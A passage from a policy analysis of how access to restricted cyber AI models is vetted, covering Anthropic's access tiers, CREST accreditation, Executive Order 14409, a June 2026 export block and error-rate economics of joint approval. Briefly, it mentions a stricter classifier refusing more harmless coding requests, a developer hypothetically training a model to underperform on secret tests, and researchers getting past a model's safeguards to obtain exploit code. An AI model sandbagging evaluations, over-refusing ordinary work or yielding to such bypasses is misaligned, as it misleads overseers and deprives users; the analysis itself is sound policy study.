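An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it is authorised to test critical systems, and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power company isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

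Anthropic doesn't say which US agencies help it review these applications or who makes the final decision, so officials may approve applications jointly with Anthropic or only advise it. The difference matters to applicants from outside the United States, who may have a good security case but be unwelcome for diplomatic reasons. It would also help them to know whom to persuade.

In June 2026 the government had the final word. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Anthropic responded by disabling both models everywhere. Two weeks later the department let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). The government approved the organisations in that group, all based in the United States. An emergency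 order about two models doesn't settle who decides in an ordinary review. Still, after that, Anthropic would probably hesitate to approve an organisation over officials' objections, even if its agreement with them allowed it to.

Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without having to meet its new entry requirements, the most demanding of any tier, and didn't need reapproval for the models they already used. Anthropic had chosen many of these members because their software was important, and a company can maintain widely used code without having any authority to test a power grid.

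The government also takes part at a stage where there may be little extra capability to control. In Anthropic's test, removing the last safeguards from Red Team Access made almost no difference to what Claude could do. Specialized Access mainly adds permission to work on systems where a mistake could be catastrophic, which justifies a closer review. But a testing firm with one recent CVE credit may get most of the same technical help after a review by Anthropic alone.

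### Using a credential for something else

The bodies behind these credentials designed their checks for their own purposes. The CVE catalogue works better when more organisations number the flaws in their products, so its operators have good reason to make joining easy. If they eased the requirements further, qualifying for Red Team Access would also become easier, even though no one had decided that more firms should have a model that writes exploits. A competent firm could also lose its credential if the body that issued it expelled the firm over unpaid fees.

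Anthropic's guidance describes no arrangement for exchanging information with these bodies. If Anthropic removed a firm for misusing Claude, CREST might never find out, and the firm could keep showing its accreditation to other developers. If CREST began investigating a firm, Anthropic might not find out until the accreditation lapsed, and it might miss the lapse too if nobody checked again. The bodies may not know that their listings help firms obtain restricted models, and without an agreement they probably have no duty to warn Anthropic about a firm they have accredited.

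Accepting a credential also gives people a new reason to want it. A CVE credit used to bring its holder some professional reputation. Now that it can help a firm get Red Team Access, a malicious group with a registered company has a reason to earn one, and reporting a minor flaw would take little effort.

Synack relies more carefully on credentials from other organizations. It sends outside researchers to test its customers' systems, and it considers applicants more quickly if they hold certain CREST certificates. Synack says every researcher must still pass its background checks and technical assessments before working for a customer, and that it keeps reviewing their performance afterwards.

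### CREST's accreditation for testers who use AI

CREST now has a credential closer to what Anthropic needs. On 28 July 2026 it launched an optional addition to its penetration-testing accreditation for firms that use AI in their tests, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports. CREST's research had found that 69% of security providers were already using AI in daily work for clients.

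Professional Security lists the first ten firms to receive the new accreditation. One of them, Solusec (2026), announced in September that the assessment covers how a firm governs its AI, whether it protects clients' data, and whether a qualified person directs and checks the work. Human supervision is particularly important when a model can carry out several stages of an attack on its own, because someone has to notice if it strays onto a system the client doesn't own. The accreditation also falls under CREST's disciplinary process, which its chief executive, Nick Benson, contrasts with voluntary agreements.

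But CREST designed the accreditation to reassure clients who buy tests. A firm could handle its clients' data and supervise its AI tools well and still be a poor choice to receive a model with few safeguards, perhaps because it operates where a government could seize its access. The requirements also come from a CREST working group, and the firms CREST accredits sell the services it assesses, so its standards may reflect what the industry finds practical. Anthropic accepts CREST accreditation without singling out the AI addition, so passing the extra assessment gives a firm no stated advantage.

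In August CREST launched a separate accreditation for firms that test AI systems for weaknesses (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). A firm could hold it without using AI in its own tests, so it is less useful for deciding who should get a cyber model.

CREST could adapt the AI addition for access decisions. Its auditors already look at a firm's data handling and technical operations, so they could also check how the firm guards its access to a restricted model and whether it gets each client's consent before a test. CREST would have to agree to tell developers when it disciplines a firm, and developers would have to tell CREST when they remove a firm's access.

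## Government and developer choosing trusted partners: US Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave US agencies a part in choosing who gets early access to the most capable cyber models. A government can know things about an applicant that neither a developer nor a professional body could find out. It also has its own reasons for favouring some organisations over others.

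### From a classified test to a list of partners

The order's full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models do cyber work, and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
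2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

In the first step, the NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order's wording leaves it unclear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models reach it, or both. IAPS, the institute behind *Asymmetry by Design*, takes the order to mean that the director designates individual models, as does Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

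The government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so officials see it before most defenders do. This needn't delay defenders if the review runs while the developer is still finishing the model. If the model is otherwise ready, defenders could wait up to a month. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

The order is much vaguer about partners than about models. It gives the purpose of early access as promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure, but sets no test of an applicant's identity, skill or security. A separate provision directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Developers' own programmes have tended to favour large organisations, so the government could correct that bias.

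| | Assessing a model | Choosing a trusted partner |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | NSA director, after consulting other officials | The order does not say |
| Who applies it | NSA director, on the usual reading | Developer and government together |
| Who can refuse release under the order | Developer | Developer; the order has no rule for disagreements |

Only the developer can refuse release under the order, because section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence for new models. A developer can stay out of the framework or give a model to an organisation that officials dislike. The government can only advise, so this isn't formally joint approval. In practice, Mondaq expects participation to be nearly compulsory, because a company that stays out risks reputational damage and closer national-security scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling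 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns instead that major developers could decline to take part, leaving gaps in coverage. It also warns that sensitive details about models would accumulate in federal systems and attract attackers. The agencies would have access to the models too and, like any other partner, would need to keep that access secure.

A general provision near the end of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the promise of a voluntary framework does not stop the Commerce Department from blocking a model under export law. Another states that the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a hospital that officials kept off the list could not use the order to challenge their decision in court.

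### The unpublished framework

The administration finalised the framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Leading technology companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to discuss it. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models from vetting. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework, and according to Semafor it had no plan to. In October the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wrote that there were still no public criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

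There is a reasonable case for keeping the model tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold, and a good test of a model's ability to attack may itself describe useful attacks. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export rules for computer chips already use public measures this way.

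The case for keeping the partner criteria secret is weaker. A water company that knew it needed hardware keys and managed laptops could buy them. A malicious applicant could prepare too, which is a drawback when the proof required is as easy to produce as a single bug report. But if the criterion is a proper security audit, an applicant can prepare only by becoming more secure. Officials would need to keep some things secret, such as which names or business connections prompt a closer look, but that doesn't justify withholding the other criteria.

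Secrecy also makes the government's approval less useful to everyone else. If officials reject a company, outsiders can't tell whether its security was poor, its country was out of favour or its executives had offended someone. They also can't tell what an approved company had to prove. A bank choosing a security firm can look up what a CREST audit covers, but it can't find out what "trusted partner" means, except that a developer and some officials were satisfied. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

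The secrecy probably also favours large developers, since they have seen the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the rules.

A columnist at Semafor partly defends the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so there is little to hide. In his view, the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones it would want to keep private. He may well be right about the purpose, but an agency that wants a head start in attacking foreign networks has a reason to keep the list of other users short, and applicants could hardly see it as a neutral judge. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days after the order,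 Trump also directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their own staff.

### The April objection

The White House had influenced access before the order existed. In April it objected to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, on grounds of security and computing capacity. An administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*).

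The security concern was credible, because Anthropic was then investigating reports that outsiders had got into the model. But the administration's relationship with the company was also hostile. *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, describes a court fight over the military's use of Anthropic's tools. It adds that the administration had criticised the company for employing former Biden officials and for its ties to organisations that donate to liberal causes. The report does not claim that politics drove the objection, mention any standard that the 70 organisations had failed, or suggest that officials examined them one by one.

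On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced its larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations. By then it had added security requirements and may have had more computing capacity. No published criterion explains why 150 organisations were acceptable in June when 70 had not been in April.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government learned of the researchers' report.

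At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass.

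The Commerce Department sent the letter under export law, not under the executive order signed ten days earlier. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department used an "is informed" notice, which lets it tell one company confidentially that a particular export now needs a licence. The notice relied on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. This is odd, as the essay notes, because the restriction applied to foreign nationals of every country. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, reports that the letter also invoked a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published in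 Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so it can apply even if nothing crosses a border. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that it is debatable whether letting someone use an AI model counts as one.

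On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) cites a source who said that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, including many of the Fortune 500. The exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that controls remained for every organisation the administration had not explicitly approved. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

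The annex made access depend on whether a person's employer was on a list, instead of on the person's nationality. A French engineer at a bank could now use Mythos 5, but only if the bank was listed. This was much closer to vetting partners, although Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to DW.

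Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, after officials asked it to delay a full launch. In a statement carried by NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The request was not an order, but it came within two weeks of the government forcing a competitor's models offline. By the end of June, officials had approved partners for two companies' models, more than a month before they finalised the framework for approving them.

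### A second check or a veto

The June episode offers some evidence that the government can check a developer's safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests, and says it stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extremely strong.

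The bypass may not have justified the shutdown. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic is right, the government closed a small gap in exchange for these extra refusals. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but the letter contained no technical argument against its account.

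The episode looks worse as a check on who gets access. The reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards. Mythos partners already had a version with fewer safeguards and permission to look for vulnerabilities, so a trick that made Fable do similar work was no reason to distrust them. They still lost the model for two weeks, and some for longer. Fear of foreign intelligence services could justify limits on Mythos as well, but the partners were few and known by name, so officials could have asked which of them were exposed to that risk before barring foreign staff at all of them.

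More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026). Some worked for companies with an interest in the outcome, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner, but they were also the defenders losing access.

On this evidence, the government had a veto and used it before stating any standard that a developer or partner could meet. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants a law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Executive Order 14409 falls well short of that.

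### Research centres as assessors

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do research under long-term arrangements with a government sponsor. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision on a model, as they do for cloud services under FedRAMP.

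Under the second change, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on their function.

The research centres would improve the assessment of models, which is separate from vetting partners. Lincoln Laboratory might find that a new model can break into a bank's network in an afternoon. That would help officials decide how strict to be with applicants, but they would still need to find out whether a particular hospital protects its passwords and employs anyone competent to use the model. A model also needs reassessing when its developer retrains it, whereas a partner needs reassessing when its staff, owners or security change.

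NIST's criteria would help applicants more, because a refused company could point to the requirement it had met. The criteria would have to cover more than what an organisation does, since one that does vital work may still have poor security. Someone would also have to check each applicant against them. A body like CREST might be better suited to that work than NIST, which mostly writes standards.

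The centres' independence is also limited. They have no stake in a developer's sales, but several depend on the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. They could correct an agency's technical mistakes, but would be less able to resist an agency that wanted a particular answer.

### Delay, favouritism and secret information

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. Delay is the more serious problem. OpenAI released four specialised cyber models in about seven months, so waiting an extra month for each would take up a good part of the time before the next release. Attackers using open models would not have to wait. Vetting partners in advance would avoid some of the delay.

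Published criteria would also make political selection harder, though not impossible. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that its vague terms give the executive wide discretion, which it could use against particular companies. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. The government could object to the partners of a developer it disliked, or leave a hospital chain off every list because it disliked the owners. With public criteria, it would at least have to explain why it had rejected a qualified applicant.

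Threat intelligence is the best reason to keep agencies involved in vetting. Suppose a small testing firm has certified staff, a clean audit and satisfied clients, but the NSA has learned from intercepted messages that a foreign intelligence service controls its owner. CREST would probably accredit the firm, and a developer would probably approve it. The NSA might be unable to share its evidence with CREST or the developer without revealing its methods. Developers can't intercept a foreign spy's messages themselves, though they do gather some intelligence by watching attackers use their models, and Anthropic has promised to show the government its threat reports before publishing them.

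This supports giving agencies the right to object to a named applicant, but not letting them write the whole list or reject 70 organisations at once. Even a single objection needs some review, because the agency may have confused the firm's owner with somebody else, and the firm cannot answer evidence it has never seen. Government security clearances raise the same problem. An official with a clearance but no connection to the agency could read the file and decide whether the evidence supports the refusal. Executive Order 14409 does not provide for such a review.

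## What a second decision-maker changes: error rates, incentives and experiments

A second decision-maker can prevent some wrong grants but may add wrong refusals. Economists have worked out how the two trade off, and a field experiment in India tested what makes outside assessors tell the truth.

### Ten thousand applicants

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of organising judges who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one judge passes it up and the next approves it. In a polyarchy, each judge can approve projects alone, so a project that one rejects can still succeed with another. Joint approval is a hierarchy. The present market for cyber models is closer to a polyarchy, because an applicant whom Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI.

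Suppose 10,000 people and organisations apply for a restricted cyber model, and 100 of them are malicious. Each screen misjudges 10% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones. All of these numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 10 | 990 |
| Joint approval, independent screens | 1 | 1,881 |
| Access on either approval, independent screens | 19 | 99 |
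| Joint approval, second party copies the first | 10 | 990 |

Under joint approval, the second screen examines the 10 malicious and 8,910 honest applicants who passed the first. It wrongly passes one of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 891 of the honest ones. When either approval is enough, the second screen examines the applicants the first one refused. It approves 891 of the 990 honest applicants in that group, but it also approves nine more malicious ones.

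Joint approval therefore stops nine attackers but also turns away 891 defenders, or 99 for each attacker. It is worth having only if a wrong grant does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That seems plausible for a model that writes exploits with few restrictions, but it probably isn't true for one that only helps to confirm a reported flaw.

The figure of 99 is the ratio of honest to malicious applicants. If one applicant in ten were malicious, joint approval would turn away 9 defenders for each attacker it stopped, and if one in a thousand were, it would turn away 999. So anything that discourages attackers from applying, such as a passport check, also weakens the case for a second screen, because a larger share of the people the screen refuses will be honest.

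A developer could also reduce wrong grants on its own by setting stricter requirements for every applicant. A second party can add information the developer lacks, such as the NSA's intelligence on a firm's owner or the results of a CREST audit. Without new information, joint approval mainly makes vetting stricter and more complicated.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later compared these structures with committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, observing that a group may avoid some of an individual's worst errors but takes up more people's time. In the example, suppose that two screens examine everyone and a third, equally accurate and independent, decides the cases where they disagree. They would admit about 3 malicious applicants and refuse 277 honest ones, fewer of each than with a single screen. The third screen would have 1,800 cases to settle, in addition to the first two screens'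 20,000 reviews. Anthropic already has a queue for Red Team Access with one set of reviewers, so this would be hard to run for every applicant, but it might be practical for the highest tiers.

The calculation changes again with two developers. If each relies on its own screen, 19 malicious applicants get a capable model from at least one of them, and 99 honest applicants get neither model. Now suppose both developers also require a pass from the same outside vetting body, which is also wrong 10% of the time. The body passes 10 malicious applicants, and only about 2 of those get a model from at least one developer. About 1,079 honest applicants get neither model. That is roughly 57 extra refusals for each attacker stopped, fewer than the 99 with one developer. But most of the refusals come from the shared body, and a defender it wrongly rejects can't get a model from either developer. A shared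 body would therefore need an appeal process more than a developer that vets alone would.

### Errors that two parties share

The good result for joint approval depends on the two screens making mistakes independently. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor, who has written on redundancy in government, making the same calculation for car brakes. If each of two circuits fails one time in ten, and a fault in one does not affect the other, both fail one time in a hundred.

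Unlike brake circuits, the screens face an opponent, because a malicious applicant prepares a story meant to convince everyone who reads it. Suppose 10 of the 100 malicious applicants have bought respectable testing firms with certified staff and real clients, while the other 90 are careless and fool nobody. Each screen still misses 10% of malicious applicants, but both miss the same 10, so joint approval admits all 10 even though neither party copied the other.

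Reviewers' mistakes about honest applicants may still be independent. For example, one reviewer might reject a freelancer because her company is new, and another might reject a different freelancer because his references are in Portuguese. Joint approval then admits 10 attackers and refuses 1,881 defenders. It refuses as many defenders as it would if the screens were fully independent, but stops no more attackers than one screen would.

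Between these extremes, the second party might adopt the first party's decision half the time and judge independently the other half. Joint approval would then admit between 5 and 6 malicious applicants and refuse about 1,436 honest ones.

A second checker can follow the first without meaning to. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) describes observations of nurses giving medicines in a children's hospital that required a second nurse to check the dose of many drugs. Almost all the required double-checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the result, such as the dose she had calculated. The required double-checks did not significantly reduce errors. Independent checks, in which the second nurse works out the answer without help, were so rare that the study can't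 show how well they work.

An access reviewer who sees "CREST-accredited" at the top of an application is in much the same position as the primed nurse. The developer could ask its reviewers to record a judgement before they see the credential, but then the credential would no longer save them time. It would be better for the vetting body and the developer to examine different evidence. The vetting body could interview the testers and call a recent client, while the developer studies how the applicant has used its less capable models. An attacker with a convincing company history might still have a suspicious usage record.

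### When each checker relies on the other

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about guards at nuclear plants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials and experts wanted more guards, but Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding them could make the plants less secure. One reason he gives, in a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, is "social shirking", in which people become less careful because they believe somebody else will deal with the problem. This can affect guards but not backup engines, because guards know about each other.

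Enough carelessness would cancel the benefit of a second screen. If two independent screens each miss a share *m* of malicious applicants, joint approval misses *m*². The single diligent screen in the example misses 10 of the 100 malicious applicants, or 10%. The pair does worse than that when *m*² is greater than 0.1, which happens when each screen misses more than about 32%.

So each party would have to become about three times as careless before adding the second did any harm, which is a fair margin. The margin is much smaller when the parties make the same mistakes. If the second party copies the first party's decision half the time, the pair does worse than the single diligent screen once each party misses about 17%.

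Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models how much care people choose to take when several of them watch a system for errors. Being careful takes effort, and if they all miss an error, they all suffer the same penalty. Cheng shows that each person misses more errors as the group grows, because their own effort is less worthwhile when a colleague might catch the error. Whether the whole group becomes less reliable depends on how quickly the effort required for extra care falls as a person relaxes.

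Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of attackers, and the effort needed to catch one more halves when the miss rate doubles. Adding a second reviewer then achieves nothing, because each would choose to miss about 32% and the pair would still miss 10%. If doubling the miss rate instead cut that effort to a quarter, each would miss about 22% and the pair a little under 5%. They relax less because relaxing slightly already saves them a lot of work. Cheng states the condition as an elasticity, in which adding people helps only if a 1% rise in the miss rate lowers the effort needed to catch one more attacker by more than 1%.

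In Cheng's model, everyone bears the full penalty. If the two reviewers in the first case expected the public to divide the blame, so that each bore only half the penalty, they would together miss 20% of attackers, twice as many as one reviewer who took all the blame. How assessors and developers divide the blame therefore affects how many attackers get in, as well as who bears the penalty afterwards.

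Neither Sagan nor Cheng measured how much real checkers relax. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made this objection to Sagan and showed how much the assumed numbers matter. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Even with those numbers, adding a second guard would raise the force's effectiveness to 84%, because two guards who are each 60% effective would both fail 16% of the time. The force becomes worse than a single guard only when it reaches five. If each new guard instead reduced the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, adding guards would bring the force close to 100% effectiveness.

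Vetting schemes usually have two or three parties, and with that few, even Sagan's pessimistic assumption leaves some benefit from adding a party. Relaxation therefore seems less dangerous than shared mistakes, at least while each party has a clear, separate job.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating a security force that keeps hiring. Shirking wasted guards, but it was infiltration that reduced security, because the organisation could not supervise all its recruits and some of them worked for the attackers. The simulation works out the consequences of Sagan's ideas but does not measure how strong the effects are in real organisations. Infiltration is still a plausible worry for access programmes, because a second vetting body means more staff who know which firms hold a restricted model and how those firms protect their accounts.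 That information could help someone steal access.

Sagan also warns that people may take more risks because they feel protected. According to the passages in Farnam Street's article, managers at the company that made the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rocket boosters first wanted to postpone its 1986 launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal. The cold had made both seals less flexible, and the shuttle exploded. A developer could make a similar mistake by monitoring approved users less closely because an outside party had vetted them. In an earlier version of the simulation, Ghaffarzadegan found that such overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but left the system exposed to any fault that affected everything at once.

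### Making a dishonest decision harder to buy

A checker may also be dishonest. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) study regulators who look after their own interests and may collude with the firm they oversee. A regulator that does all the monitoring can hide whatever would hurt the firm, so it has a lot to offer in a corrupt deal. Laffont and Martimort propose dividing the tasks and the monitoring among several regulators, which gives each less freedom to do favours. In their model, competition between the regulators also makes it easier to design rules that make corrupt deals unprofitable, provided that the firm would accept the regulators' offers whatever it has to hide.

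Suppose access to a cyber model is worth $100,000 to a criminal. If one body decides, he might pay nearly that much for its approval. If an honest second body would catch him nine times out of ten, the first body's approval is worth only about $10,000 to him. He would need to corrupt both to be sure of getting access.

Cash bribes are probably not the main danger in this field, but the same reasoning applies to leniency towards paying clients. If the developer is likely to refuse a weak client anyway, an assessor gains less from passing that client, and the client has less reason to look for a lenient assessor.

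A second decision-maker adds a separate check only if the two parties decide independently. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that making officials decide in pairs increased corruption in a laboratory bribery game. The partners exchanged messages before deciding, and the wish to make money dominated their discussions. A game played for small sums is very different from a review by an AI company and a government agency, but it illustrates that two people who reach a decision together are not two separate checks. In Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government for Specialized Access, an applicant faces two checks if officials reach their own view before talking to Anthropic, but something closer to one if the two sides settle each case in conversation.

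Giving a second party a veto also lets it ask for something in return for its approval. The commitments the Commerce Department obtained from Anthropic in June before lifting its controls may have been sensible, but an agency or assessor with less public-spirited aims could bargain in the same way, and a small defender would have little to offer.

### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about outside assessors comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

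Gujarat had already divided the roles. Private auditors measured each plant's pollution, and the regulator decided what to do about it. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, an arrangement the payment-card industry also uses. The safeguards were strong on paper: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

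In practice the audits were of little use. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for one, well below the roughly 40,000 that Duflo and colleagues estimated for properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements. When the researchers had other experts repeat the readings, they found that 29% of audits under the ordinary system had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

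The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a different system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, chosen at random.
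- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, a drop of 23 percentage points. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one, and the dirtiest plants had cut pollution most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

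Some certified audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new one, so the improvement came from the different terms rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

This is a problem for access programmes that rely on accreditation, because accreditation covers the assessing firm and not the terms of each job. The auditors in Gujarat all had certificates. A developer that accepts reports from accredited assessors should also ask who chose the assessor, who paid, and whether anyone might repeat the work.

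The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them (apart from accuracy pay, which began in the second year). Random assignment may have been enough, since it stopped plants from looking for a lenient auditor. Or auditors may have become honest because they feared the repeat visits, regardless of who paid them. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat visits would leave room for secret payments from the plant, while repeat visits alone would do little if a reputation for leniency still won business. They also have some evidence that accuracy pay improved reporting further, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

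This matters to a developer because the changes differ in cost and difficulty. Having applicants pay into a central fund is fairly easy to arrange. Assigning assessors at random is harder when only a few understand penetration testing, and firms might object to opening their systems to an assessor who also works for a competitor. A programme that adopted only the central fund could not assume an improvement close to 80%.

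Pollution is also easier to measure than an applicant's intentions. An engineer can resample the same chimney ten days later, but a malicious firm may behave perfectly until it has access. The lesson from Gujarat applies best to facts that a second visit can establish, such as the hardware keys and background checks that Anthropic takes largely on trust. Unannounced visits to one in five approved firms would give the others a reason to be truthful.

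### Checking the vetting itself

Repeating a sample of decisions would reveal wrongful refusals much more readily than wrongful approvals. In the example of 10,000 applicants, a single screen refuses 1,080 people, of whom 990 are honest. If an independent reviewer re-examined a random fifth of the refusals, the reviewer would recognise most of the roughly 198 honest defenders in the sample. A programme could learn in a few weeks that it was refusing too many people.

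Wrong grants are much harder to find this way. The screen approves 8,920 applicants, only 10 of whom are malicious. A random fifth of the approvals would include about 2 of them, who would already have fooled one careful reviewer. In Gujarat, an auditor's pay could depend on accuracy because the repeat visits found many errors. Two cases are too few to base a vetting body's pay on, and if the programme rewarded it only for catching attackers, the body would do best by refusing almost everyone.

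Nuclear plants have the same problem, since terrorists rarely attack them. US plants deal with it by staging mock attacks, and Bunn recommended using the results to learn how guards behave in forces of different sizes. He wanted people outside the guard force to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the possibility that they shirk. One weakness is that the guards know when an exercise is taking place.

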